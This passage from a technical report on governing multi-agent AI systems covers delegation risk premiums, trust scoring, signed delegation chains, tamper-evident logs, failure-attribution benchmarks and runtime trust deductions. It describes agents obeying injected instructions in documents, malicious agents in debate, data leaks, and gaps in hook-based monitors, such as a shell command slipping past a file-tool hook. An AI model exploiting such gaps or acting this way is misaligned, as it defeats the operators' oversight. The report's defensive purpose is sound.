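A short observation period doesn't reveal much either. *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (2026), a draft standard for scoring agents by who delegates to them, requires at least 10 delegation records before it publishes an agent's score. A sub-agent that misbehaves in one task out of twenty has a 60% chance of completing ten tasks without misbehaving. Raising the threshold to 100 tasks would cut that chance to less than 1%, but would leave the orchestrator uncharged for ten times as long.

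One alternative to a fixed threshold is to start with an estimate of an agent's trustworthiness and revise it after every task. Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Dynamics*, part of a website about pricing delegated work, assumes that a trustworthy agent produces a good outcome 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 30% of the time. If a new agent is equally likely to be either, the probability that it is trustworthy rises from 0.5 to 0.76 after one good outcome and to about 0.997 after five. The orchestrator's risk charge would be highest for a new sub-agent and would fall gradually as the sub-agent produced good outcomes, instead of dropping suddenly at a threshold.

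Suppose each bad outcome costs $1,000. The framework multiplies this by the chance that the agent is untrustworthy and by the 70% failure rate of such agents, giving a charge of $350 at the start, $168 after one success and about $2 after five. The last figure is too low because it omits failures by trustworthy agents, which fail 5% of the time. Including those failures raises the charge to about $52. Five successes are also weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks. A document reader that handles five ordinary payslips correctly may still obey the first one that contains hidden instructions.

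A bank could combine the two approaches. It would charge immediately for dangerous tools and sensitive data, which it can read from the configuration, and apply the gate or the gradual revision only to the part of the premium that depends on behaviour.

### Trust that passes from rater to rated

Computer scientists worked on trust in networks of strangers long before AI agents existed. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presented an algorithm for file-sharing networks, where anyone could offer a corrupted file under a popular name. EigenTrust gives each peer, or member of the network, a single trust value based on its history of uploads.

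Each peer i first counts its satisfactory downloads from peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. If the result is negative, it becomes zero. Dividing by the total for all the peers that i has rated gives a share, cᵢⱼ. If peer i had a net balance of eight good downloads from one peer and two from another, the shares would be 0.8 and 0.2. A peer's overall trust t then depends on the opinions of the others, weighted by how much the network trusts them:

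tᵢ = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + a × pᵢ

Here p is a fixed allocation of trust to a few peers that everyone accepts at the outset, and a sets the weight of that allocation. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the values settle. The fixed allocation stops a group of malicious peers from building up trust merely by rating one another highly.

EigenTrust has a cold-start problem similar to the one behind KYA's gate. A newcomer has no ratings, so its trust is zero. EigenTrust also sets negative balances to zero, so a newcomer looks the same as a peer known for bad files. Kamvar and colleagues had peers choose a source with zero trust 10% of the time so that newcomers could earn a reputation. That is tolerable if a bad choice means a corrupted song, but a bank is unlikely to send a tenth of its loan files to unknown agents. It could instead send them copies of old files with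 known answers.

The subtraction also discards information. A peer with 100 good downloads and 90 bad ones gets the same balance as a peer with 10 good ones and no bad ones. For an AI agent, 90 failures in 190 tasks would matter a great deal.

*Agent Quality Graph* applies similar mathematics to delegation. It adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links they receive, so that an agent's score depends on the scores of the agents that delegate to it. A delegation's weight halves every 90 days, and an agent can have different scores for different kinds of task.

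In both systems, trust passes from a service's user to its provider. KYA's premium passes risk the opposite way, from the sub-agent to the orchestrator. If a well-regarded orchestrator called a dangerous sub-agent, the sub-agent's standing would rise in *Agent Quality Graph*, while the orchestrator's score would worsen in KYA. A designer could reverse the links so that risk passes to orchestrators, but would then have to decide how to count a sub-agent that many orchestrators share.

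### Measuring influence on the final answer

KYA raises an orchestrator's risk score for every high-risk agent it may call, regardless of how much it relies on that agent. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures reliance directly, though it does so to find malicious agents.

Their method divides a conversation between agents into rounds and treats each agent in each round as a separate point in a graph. A language model outside the system reads each message and the recipient's next output. It scores the link 1 if the recipient built on the message, −1 if the recipient contradicted it and 0 if the message made little difference. In the last round, each agent gets a score of 1 if its answer matches the system's final answer and −1 otherwise. The method then works backwards. If agent i sent messages to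 k recipients, its score in that round is:

S(i) = (1/k) × sum over recipients j of g(i, j) × S(j)

where g is the score of the link. For example, if an agent sends messages to two others that both end up agreeing with the final answer, its score is 1 if both built on its message and 0 if one built on it and the other rejected it. An agent also gets credit when a recipient rejects its message and then turns out to disagree with the final answer, since −1 times −1 is 1.

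Finally, the method averages each agent's scores over the rounds and calculates the mean absolute difference between that average and the other agents' averages. If the result is at least 1.5, out of a possible 2, the method treats the agent as malicious and deletes its outgoing messages. This can catch both an attacker that the other agents ignored and one that persuaded them, because either can end up with an average far from the others.

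Wu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with five GPT-4o agents discussing each question as equals. The agents answered 88.4% of questions correctly without an attack, 76.3% when an attacker argued for wrong answers, and 85.4% when the method defended against the attack. The best competing defence reached 83.7%. The method identified malicious agents with over 90% accuracy across five kinds of attack and added less than 10% to the running time.

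The method depends on honest agents being in the majority. Suppose two of five agents are malicious and score −1 while the other three score 1. Each malicious agent's score then differs from the others' by 1.5 on average, and the method removes both. If three agents are malicious and win the argument, the method removes the two honest ones by the same calculation. Comparing scores also makes most sense when the agents are answering the same question. In the loan fleet, one agent checks identities and another searches a sanctions list, so a large difference between their scores might only reflect their different jobs.

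The method can't replace a premium because it analyses completed runs, and the static score has to exist before the orchestrator starts. But its link scores could improve the premium later. If the Triage Agent almost always acted on the Risk Review Agent's output in the recorded runs and usually ignored another sub-agent's, the bank could justify a higher premium for the Risk Review Agent. However, an agent that had little influence on past decisions might have a tool that could cause one large loss.

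### Capping the sub-agent instead

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit handles delegation by limiting the sub-agent. It scores agents' trust from 0 to 1,000, and new agents normally start at 500. *ADR 0016* (2026), Microsoft's record of a design decision, explains that an agent with a score of 300 could previously create a sub-agent that started at 500 and might eventually reach 1,000. The low-trust agent could thus gain powers through its sub-agent that it didn't have itself.

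Under the new rule, the score of the parent, the agent that delegates, becomes a ceiling for the child:

child's starting score = min(normal starting score, parent's score)

Good behaviour can raise the child's score only as far as the ceiling. If the child delegates, the next agent's ceiling is at most the child's, so the limit never rises along the chain. With ceilings of 700, 450 and 600 requested at successive levels, the last agent would get a ceiling of 450.

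Microsoft acknowledges that a parent's low score may hold back a capable sub-agent. This is more serious because, according to Microsoft's *Advanced trust and behavior*, the toolkit by default revokes an agent whose score drops below 300. A sub-agent created by a parent with a score of 300 would therefore start at that threshold and be revoked after its first deduction.

The ceiling prevents a weak orchestrator from gaining power through a strong sub-agent, while the premium flags to reviewers an orchestrator that can call a dangerous one. The ceiling never lowers a parent's score, so an orchestrator with a score of 900 could call an agent with override powers and keep its 900. KYA's premium puts the Triage Agent in a review queue but doesn't restrict the Risk Review Agent. A company can use both if it keeps the scales separate, since a high number is good in Microsoft's system and bad in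 KYA's static score.

### Charging by expected loss

A premium in points can rank orchestrators for review, but it doesn't correspond to any amount of harm. Insurers usually begin with expected loss, which they calculate by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its cost and adding the results.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Accounting* explains the idea with a woman called Alice who pays a courier, Bob, $50 to deliver a gem worth $1,000. There is a 2% chance that Bob loses the gem and a 1% chance that he steals it:

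expected loss = 0.02 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $30

After the fee and the expected loss, the delivery is worth $920 to Alice. She then hires a manager, Xavier, for $100, and Xavier pays Bob $50 to do the job. Xavier has to compensate Alice if Bob fails, so Xavier now bears Bob's $30 expected loss, which reduces Xavier's profit from $50 to $20. Alice still has a $33 exposure, but it is now to Xavier. An orchestrator is in Xavier's position, except that the company behind it would have to pay.

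In the loan fleet, this method could distinguish between sub-agents that KYA treats alike. Suppose one high-risk agent wrongly overrides one application in 1,000, at an average cost of $20,000, and another causes a data leak once in 10,000 applications, at a cost of $5 million. Their expected losses are $20 and $500 per application, but KYA would add 8 points for each. A charge based on expected loss would also depend on how often the orchestrator used each agent, and a fifth agent would add as much to the charge as the first if it was equally dangerous.

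Adding up the losses is not always right. Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk at Scale* argues that risk grows more slowly than the number of components when their errors are independent and average out, and faster when the errors are correlated or the components can do harm together. Three agents built on the same model may all fail on the same document. If their losses simply add up, this correlation raises the chance of a very large total loss but leaves the average total unchanged. The average changes when the agents interact, for instance when a false summary from one leads another to approve a loan.

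Insurers also care about very large losses. *Delegation Accounting* gives an organisation a complexity score, with 2 points for each layer of delegation, 1 for each parallel delegate and 3 for each undocumented relationship, among other things. A higher score widens the range around the expected loss without changing the expected loss itself. In one example, an expected loss of $5,000 a year has a range of $0 to $37,000 because the organisation is so complex, and the insurer charges $45,000. Simplifying the organisation lowers the premium to about $8,000. The conversion from complexity points to percentages is as much a matter of judgement as KYA's weights, but the resulting premium includes a charge for uncertainty about what a delegation chain will do, which KYA's premium leaves out.

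Expected-loss pricing requires probabilities, and nobody has them for new combinations of agents. Multiplying a guess of one in 1,000 by a guess of $20,000 gives a dollar figure that looks more reliable than it is. A points score can at least be used from the first day, and a reviewer who disagrees with it can see how many points each feature added.

### What calibration would need

Calibration means adjusting the weights until the scores match observed outcomes. A fairly simple test of the premium is to compare two groups of orchestrators that all score 61. In the first group, 8 of those points are a premium for a high-risk sub-agent. Orchestrators in the second group have no premium but get 8 more points from their own tools and data. If 8 points is the right premium, the two groups should cause about the same amount of harm.

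That test requires a record of each orchestrator's configuration at the time, including the agents it could call and their scores. It also requires the number of tasks delegated to each agent, including those that went well, because ten incidents in 1,000 tasks suggest much more risk than ten in a million. For each incident, the record should identify the sub-agent involved, state the cost, and distinguish attempts that the software blocked from harm that occurred. To set the gate, investigators would need to know how many tasks a sub-agent had completed before its first incident.

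Estimating a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 comparable tasks. If the rate is one in 10,000, seeing even ten failures takes about 100,000 tasks. Several companies would probably have to pool their records to get that many, and they would need to agree on what counts as an incident.

Reviews complicate the comparison because a high score may lead a bank to fix an orchestrator before deployment. That orchestrator may then cause fewer incidents than one with a medium score, and a careless analyst could conclude that the high score was wrong. The data must therefore include which agents were reviewed and what changed as a result.

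Little of this exists for KYA. Its first three versions all appeared on 27 May 2026, according to *recent updates for veldt-kya* (2026), the release feed on PyPI, the public index for Python packages. To check the weights, Quadri reconstructed the configuration of a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a database in July 2025. The configuration scored 91, or critical, but Quadri calls this one data point and not a calibration study. The plan is to calibrate the weights with data from companies that use the software. To protect privacy, those companies would send only counts of events, which could show whether high-risk sub-agents misbehave more often but not how much harm their misbehaviour causes.

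Even good data might not lower every customer's charges, because KYA lets a customer raise a weight above the platform's default but never reduce it below. If a bank found that its high-risk sub-agents should count for 3 points each instead of 8, it would have to persuade the platform's administrator to change the default.

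## What must be recorded to trace a harmful act back through a chain of agents?

Suppose customer data leaves the bank, and the only log entry about it records that the Risk Review Agent sent an applicant's file to an outside service at 10:42. The entry identifies the agent that acted, but not who asked for the work, which agent delegated it, what permission covered it, or what the Risk Review Agent had read beforehand.

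Without the delegating agent's name, the bank cannot attribute anything to an orchestrator. Without the permission, it cannot tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or used authority it should never have had. Without the text, it cannot tell whether the agent was deceived or careless.

| Missing information | Record that supplies it |
|---|---|
| Who asked | An identity for the person or program that started the task |
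| Who delegated | A signed statement for each handover |
| Under what authority | The limits and expiry time of the permission, and whether it was still valid when the agent acted |
| What was passed on | The full input that each agent received |

Research logs often omit the inputs, which makes failures harder to trace. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had a language model look for the agent and the step responsible. With the complete record, the model identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system's setup, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

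Recording full inputs creates a privacy problem, since a loan log would contain social security numbers. *Auditable Agents* suggests encryption and hashed summaries, among other remedies. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and an investigator can use it later to confirm that a stored payslip is the one the agent read.

### Identities and signed handovers

If all four agents log in under one bank account name, every log entry shows that account rather than the agent that acted. Each agent therefore needs its own name and cryptographic key. Each running copy also needs a number linked to that name, because a sub-agent may exist for only one task.

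An agent with its own key can sign what it delegates. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. When the Triage Agent hands over a loan application, it can sign a statement that the Risk Review Agent may read the income file and recommend a decision until 5 p.m., but may not contact outside services. The statement refers to the underwriter's signed request, which gave the Triage Agent its authority. If the Risk Review Agent delegates further, it signs another statement that refers to this one. An investigator can then follow the references from the agent that acted to the person who made the original request.

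Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, call this narrowing of authority "attenuation." They want the limits to be passed along with the delegation, and they want the log to record what authority an agent claimed, on what conditions, and where in the chain the decision to act occurred. If the underwriter cancels the request at 10:41, a system that checks authority only at the start of a session will still allow the transfer at 10:42. Even a check at the last moment can coincide with a cancellation, so the log must record the time of the check, the time of the cancellation, and the outcome.

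A signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having delegated the work, but it doesn't record why the signer did so. In the payslip fraud, the Triage Agent would have signed a valid request for an override because a false summary had misled it.

Many companies already use a system that can carry part of the chain. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act for a person without knowing the person's password. The program presents a token, which is a digital pass that an authorisation server has issued. An extension called RFC 8693, published in 2020, lets a program exchange one token for another and list the parties acting for the original person. After two exchanges, part of the Risk Review Agent's token might look like this:

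```
{"sub": "underwriter",
 "act": {"sub": "risk-review",
         "act": {"sub": "loan-triage"}}}
```

The first "sub" identifies the person the agents act for, and "act" is the actor claim. The outermost actor, Risk Review, is using the token now. Loan Triage, nested inside, acted before it.

RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors in the list as information only. A service that follows the standard decides on access from the token's main contents and the current actor, so it would not refuse the Risk Review Agent because of something the Triage Agent had done. The authorisation server writes the list, and the agents do not sign their own entries. The list is complete only if the agents exchange tokens at every handover. If the Triage Agent instead gives its own token to the Risk Review Agent, the Risk Review Agent never appears in the list.

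### Horton

In 2007, long before language-model agents existed, Mark Miller, James Donnelley and Alan Karp, who also edits the draft by Bucci and Lu, presented a design for assigning responsibility at each handover. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* calls the design Horton and starts from capability systems, in which holding an unforgeable reference to a resource is itself the permission to use it, much as holding a key is enough to open a door. Capabilities make it easy to give a program very little power, but they don't identify who used them.

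Suppose Alice can use Carol's service and wants Bob to use it too. If Alice gave Bob a copy of her key, Carol could not distinguish Bob's requests from Alice's. Under Horton, Carol's software instead creates separate access for Bob, and records Bob as its user and Alice as the person who introduced him. Carol holds Bob responsible for his requests and can cut him off without cutting off Alice.

In the loan fleet, Alice would be the Triage Agent, Bob the Risk Review Agent and Carol the service that carries out overrides. Recording Alice's name matters most if Carol has never dealt with Bob before, since Alice could have invented him to avoid blame. Horton cannot reveal everyone behind a request. If Bob secretly acts for a fourth party, Carol can hold Bob responsible but has no record of that party. Quadri classes Horton as audit-time attribution, in contrast to the tag that KYA uses to lower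 an orchestrator's trust score during operation. Carol could, however, act on her record immediately.

### A log that reveals tampering

All these records are useless if someone can quietly change them. KYA protects its log with a hash chain, in which the code stored with each entry depends on the code before it:

codeᵢ = H(key, codeᵢ₋₁ + entryᵢ)

H is a hash function that also uses a secret key. Changing a single character of an entry produces a completely different code. Quadri follows one loan application through the log:

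1. The software writes the underwriter's request as entry 0 and computes its code from the entry, the key and a fixed starting value.
2. The Triage Agent's calls to its three sub-agents become entries 1 to 3, each with a code that depends on the previous one.
3. The identity check (entry 4), the sanctions search (5), the Risk Review Agent's reasoning (6 to 8), the software's verdict on the proposed action (9) and the answer to the underwriter (10) follow in the same way.
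4. To check the log, an auditor who has the key recalculates every code and compares it with the stored one.

Suppose an employee edits entry 5 to hide a missed sanctions match. The stored code no longer fits the entry, and the employee cannot compute a new one without the key. A new code for entry 5 also would not fit entry 6.

KYA has a separate record type for messages that delegate work, but in the example Quadri records the Triage Agent's delegations as ordinary tool calls. An investigator who searched for delegation messages would miss them.

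Checking the chain's codes takes the same key as making them, so anyone who can verify the log can also rewrite it from the beginning. Quadri acknowledges this and leaves to future work a version that no single party could forge. *Auditable Agents* ranks logs on four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signatures let an outsider check a log without being able to forge it, but the bank would still hold the private key and could sign a new version. If the bank lodged its latest code with an outside party every evening, it could no longer alter entries from earlier days unnoticed.

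Someone could also delete entries from the end of the chain. If entries 9 and 10 disappear, entries 0 to 8 still verify, so the auditor needs another source to know how long the chain should be. KYA keeps a separate chain for each run so that agents working on different applications do not have to wait for one another. Deleting one application's entire chain would therefore leave all the others intact.

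A chained log cannot prove that its entries were true or complete when the software wrote them. If the Document Verification Agent reported nothing odd about a doctored payslip, the log preserves that false report. *Auditable Agents* adds that later analysis cannot recover information that left no trace, and that signing an old log protects it only against changes made after the signing.

Keeping such records need not add much delay. *Auditable Agents* describes Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But it reliably records only the calling agent and its session, not the full chain of delegation. It would have protected the single line about the leak but not added the names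 missing from it.

### Measuring how much of the chain survives

*Auditable Agents* proposes two measures. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log preserves the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the original requester. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links an investigator can recover, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap.

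Take four actions from one loan application:

| Action | True chain | Identified in the log | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Document Verification, Loan Triage, underwriter | All three | 3 of 3 |
| Sanctions search | Sanctions Screening, Loan Triage, underwriter | Sanctions Screening and underwriter | 1 of 3 |
| Data export | Risk Review, Loan Triage, underwriter | Risk Review and Loan Triage | 2 of 3 |
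| Result returned | Loan Triage, underwriter | Both | 2 of 2 |

attribution completeness = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

attribution chain depth = (3 + 1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2

The sanctions search counts for only one link, even though the log names the underwriter, because the Triage Agent is missing in between. A depth of 2 means little without the true average, which is 2.75. Completeness gives every action equal weight, so a log could score 99% even if the only chain it lacks is the one behind the leak. Both measures require the true chain, so an operator can calculate them only in a test where that chain is already known.

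When agents' names are missing from the record, the text they wrote may help identify them. *Auditable Agents* reports on implicit execution tracing, which adds a faint statistical pattern, linked to a secret key, to each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level accuracy was 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The operator has to build in the pattern beforehand, and the pattern can show who wrote a passage but not who requested it.

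### From the chain to the cause

Even a complete chain does not identify the cause of a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against assigning responsibility to the last visible error, which may only be where the problem became apparent. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which several agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales. A small model blamed the agent whose code produced an error at step 6, but the real mistake was at step 2, where a web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date.

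Who&When is the standard benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure, and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built it from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and if several qualify, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

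AgenTracer replaces the experts with automatic labelling. For each failed run, a language model given the right answer proposed a correction to one step at a time. The software replayed the rest of the run after each correction and stopped at the first one that led to success. In successful runs, the software damaged a step and, if the run then failed, labelled that step as the error. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these examples to train a fairly small model, AgenTracer-8B. The training rewarded the model for naming the right agent and for coming close to the right step. A guess one step away earned 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps away earned 14%.

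*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general-purpose models on the same benchmark, Who&When. One part of the benchmark contains shorter runs by teams of agents that an algorithm assembled, and the other contains longer runs by a system that people designed. The first two rows below come from the AgenTracer study and show results for models that were not given the right answer.

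| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

General-purpose models have apparently overtaken AgenTracer-8B, most clearly at finding the faulty step. The size of their lead is uncertain because the percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28 long runs, about half the benchmark. Opus 4.8 found the faulty step in just one more long run than Opus 5. A bank that relied on any of these models to find the faulty step in a long run would still be wrong more often than right.

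*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces DuoTrace, a filter that first narrows down the log by detecting abnormal runs and giving the model selected evidence from them. Adding it to six existing methods improved accuracy by 11.2% in identifying the agent at fault and 7.7% in identifying the step.

High accuracy at locating failures can be misleading if the labels tend to mark the same position. In one set of retail tasks in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a rule that always named the last step was right 96% of the time without using the log. Many of those failures were omissions, which were labeled at the step where the agent gave up. The paper therefore compares each method with the best of three simple rules, which always name the first, middle and last step respectively.

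This concern also affects the most surprising result from Zheng and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the faulty step from a model's internal activity. For one small model, Qwen 7B, a probe found the right step in 48% of short runs, while the best method of asking the model directly found it in 14%. They conclude that models hold information about the failure that does not appear in their answers. But the probes learned from labelled runs, so part of their advantage may come from learning where the labels usually fall.

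Experts can disagree about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 failed runs differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The benchmark keeps every answer and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. The different answers that models gave when asked several times matched the experts' views well. A governance system could likewise store a ranked list of suspects with reasons, because a penalty based on a single name would conceal the disagreement.

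### How one test can name both agents or neither

Who&When and AgenTracer both use counterfactual attribution, a test of whether the outcome would have been different if an agent had acted differently. The test works well when there is one mistake but has problems when there are two or more.

Suppose the Document Verification Agent wrongly reports that the bank has approved an exception for a customer. The Risk Review Agent is supposed to check the register of exceptions but skips the check and overrides the refusal. Either a correct report or the check would have prevented the bad loan, so both agents meet the test. Who&When then attributes the failure to the Document Verification Agent because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't, so they would attribute this one to the Risk Review Agent. The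 same log gives different answers under the two published rules, so an operator has to choose one before using the result to lower anyone's score.

Now suppose that the Document Verification Agent and the Risk Review Agent each independently send the same applicant's file to a fraudster. If only one agent were corrected, the fraudster would still have received the file from the other. The test therefore identifies neither agent, although both leaked the file.

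This result depends on how the replay works. Under the definition in Who&When, the actions after a correction also become correct, so correcting the first leak would remove the second, and the test would identify whichever agent leaked first. AgenTracer reruns the later agents as normal, so it would probably find no decisive step here. When it finds none, it adds no example to the training data, so AgenTracer-8B learned only from failures that changing one step could fix.

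An investigator can catch the double leak by correcting two steps at once, but this takes many more replays. The long runs in Who&When average 29 steps. For a run of that length, correcting each step on its own takes 29 replays, and correcting every pair takes 406.

A language model may behave differently each time it runs, so a replay can also succeed by chance. Suppose a failed task would succeed 30% of the time if the bank ran it again unchanged. A procedure that replays once from each step and stops at the first success would have a 66% chance of identifying one of the first three steps as the cause, even if all three were harmless. Investigators can account for chance by replaying each step many times, with and without the correction, and comparing the success rates. Replay has brought only a modest gain so far. When Chen and colleagues let an investigating agent rerun parts of the task,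 its accuracy in finding the responsible step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Harm with no faulty agent

Sometimes harm occurs even though no agent made a mistake. Suppose the Risk Review Agent may approve loans of up to $50,000, and the bank considers it unsafe to lend more than $150,000 to one person. Four copies of the agent each approve a $40,000 loan to a different company, but the same person owns all four companies, so the loans to that owner total $160,000. Every copy followed its instructions, and no agent had the job of adding up the loans.

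The counterfactual test gives odd results here. Refusing any one of the four loans would have reduced the total to $120,000, so the test identifies all four copies as causes. With a fifth loan, the total would be $200,000 and refusing one would still leave $160,000, so the test would identify none of the copies as causes, even though the harm would be greater.

For harms that arise jointly, *Auditable Agents* replaces the chain with a graph that links two components if one's output influenced the other's action. The graph would help trace a false summary that passed through several agents, but it would not be enough for the four loans, because the copies never communicated. The owner and the lending limit connect them, so the log also has to include the shared data and the rules that applied at the time.

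*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* makes a similar point with a fraud detector that gives a payment a score of 0.72. The threshold for human review is 0.75, so the payment goes through, and it proves fraudulent. The score may have been reasonable, and the threshold may have been reasonable for most payments, but the combination failed for this one. To investigate, the company needs a record of the score, the threshold and the reasons for choosing that threshold. The person who should act on the findings may be whoever set the threshold, and that person is not in the delegation chain.

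The problem is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between such agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If the four loans came from four banks, each bank would have a complete, tamper-evident record of a sensible decision, but no record would contain the total. *Auditable Agents* lists combining partial records from several parties as an unsolved problem. To combine their records, the banks would need a common way to identify the owner and permission to share the amounts.

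## How does a runtime penalty reach the orchestrator when a sub-agent misbehaves?

When a sub-agent misbehaves, KYA attaches the orchestrator's name to the signal and subtracts points from the orchestrator's trust counter while the agents are still running. This takes milliseconds because nobody has to find out why the sub-agent misbehaved. For the same reason, an orchestrator that acted on a forged summary loses the same number of points as one that ignored a warning. An investigator with a full record of the delegation chain can instead decide days later which agents to penalise.

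### From a refused tool call to a deduction

KYA relies largely on hooks to monitor what agents do. A hook is code that a developer attaches to an agent to run at a set point, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a hook that runs before an agent writes or edits a file. It checks the tool's input and refuses the call if the target is a .env file (a settings file that often contains passwords).

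In the loan fleet, a penalty would reach the Triage Agent in four steps:

1. The Triage Agent calls the Risk Review Agent. The log entry for the call carries the tag "actor_agent_key=triage". An agent key is just an identifier, with no cryptographic role, and the actor key identifies the agent that KYA will charge.
2. The Risk Review Agent tries to use the forbidden export tool, and the software refuses the call.
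3. The software emits a signal that gives the kind of misbehaviour and carries the actor key.
4. KYA looks up the Triage Agent's trust counter, subtracts the points for that kind of signal and saves the result.

The counter persists across runs. KYA keeps one for every principal, including agents, human users and automated jobs, and applies the same rules to all of them. Quadri measured how long it takes to record and save a signal. With a PostgreSQL database, the median was 7.3 milliseconds, and 99% of signals took less than 21 milliseconds. A language model takes much longer to reply, so the score can fall before the orchestrator takes its next step.

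Several sub-agents may misbehave at the same moment, and all their deductions go to one counter. If two programs both read a score of 50, subtract 3 and save 47, one deduction is lost and the score is 47 instead of 44. Quadri tested simultaneous writes on four databases. All four passed when the writes came from one running program, but only PostgreSQL and MySQL passed when they came from separate programs. SQLite, the package's default, needs an external lock or a rule that only one program writes for each run.

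A hook also runs only for the activity it covers. Anthropic's example covers two file tools, so it does not run if the agent writes the same file with a shell command. KYA fills in the actor key automatically at three hook points, in the Claude Agent SDK, LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. For many other frameworks, such as CrewAI, Quadri lists only an adapter, which translates an agent's configuration so that KYA can score it. An orchestrator built on one of those frameworks could carry a delegation premium but not receive the automatic debit.

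KYA can also read activity records in OpenTelemetry, a standard format that many monitoring tools produce. A sub-agent's records may arrive separately from its orchestrator's, so KYA keeps a temporary list that matches them to the same run. If a record arrives after its entry has expired, KYA presumably can't match it to the run, and the orchestrator might then avoid the deduction.

### How fast trust falls

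Every counter starts at 50 and stays between 0 and 100. Between those limits:

trust = 50 − (sum of deduction × number of signals, for each kind of signal) + recovery

Quadri divides the scale into four buckets: trusted (75 and above), neutral (40 to 74), risky (15 to 39) and blocked (below 15). Each forbidden-tool signal subtracts 3 points, so the counter stands at 47, 44 and 41 after the first three. The fourth lowers it to 38, which is risky, and the twelfth lowers it from 17 to 14, which is blocked.

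The table gives the same calculation for the other signals, assuming no recovery. The deductions for policy violations, unsupported answers and incoming attacks come from Veldt Labs' package page, and the rest come from Quadri. The column for scores below 45 uses the threshold from that page's budget example.

| Signal | Deduction | Below 45 | Risky | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to reach another customer's data | 15 | 1st | 1st | 3rd |
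| Data leak | 10 | 1st | 2nd | 4th |
| Policy violation, such as harmful output | 7 | 1st | 2nd | 6th |
| Answer that the source material does not support | 5 | 2nd | 3rd | 8th |
| Forbidden tool | 3 | 2nd | 4th | 12th |
| Tool refused because the caller lacks the right role | 2 | 3rd | 6th | 18th |
| Action vetoed by a governance rule | 2 | 3rd | 6th | 18th |
| Incoming attack, even if the agent resisted it | 1 | 6th | 11th | 36th |

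A single data leak leaves the counter at 40, the lowest neutral score, so any further signal makes the orchestrator risky. Different signals add up, so one leak and one forbidden-tool attempt bring the counter to 37.

The sizes of the deductions don't quite match the reasons given for them. Quadri calls an attempt to use a forbidden tool the strongest single signal, because it shows an agent trying to act outside its configured abilities, but three other kinds of misbehaviour carry deductions at least twice as large. Quality problems, such as unsupported answers, are meant to count for less than misbehaviour because the software misidentifies them more often. That reasoning may apply only to KYA's separate misbehaviour score, but a bank adopting the trust counter would still lower an orchestrator's standing more for a sub-agent's unsupported answer than for its attempt to use a forbidden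 tool.

If a bank raised the forbidden-tool deduction from 3 (the default) to 5, the Triage Agent would become risky at the 3rd signal and be blocked at the 8th.

The size of the penalty also depends on what counts as one signal. In the export tool incident, Quadri describes one attempted call that triggers three detections: a refused tool, a policy violation and a forbidden-tool attempt. If KYA deducted points for all three, the Triage Agent would lose 2 + 7 + 3 = 12 points per call, making it risky after one call and blocked after three. The published timeline of 4 and 12 calls is based on a deduction of only 3 points per call, which implies that KYA merges the detections or deducts points for just one of them. Operators need to know whether KYA counts the detections separately, because that would make the penalty four times as large.

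### Recovery at an unknown rate

Trust recovers over time, but neither Quadri nor Veldt Labs' package page gives the rate. The meaning of the buckets depends largely on that rate, because an orchestrator that became risky this morning might be neutral again by tonight or still risky next year.

Another company, Palo Alto Networks, publishes its scoring rule in *User Risk Scoring*. The product scores employees from 5 to 100, and higher scores are worse. The influence of each incident halves about every 30 days, and a user with no new incidents gradually returns to 5.

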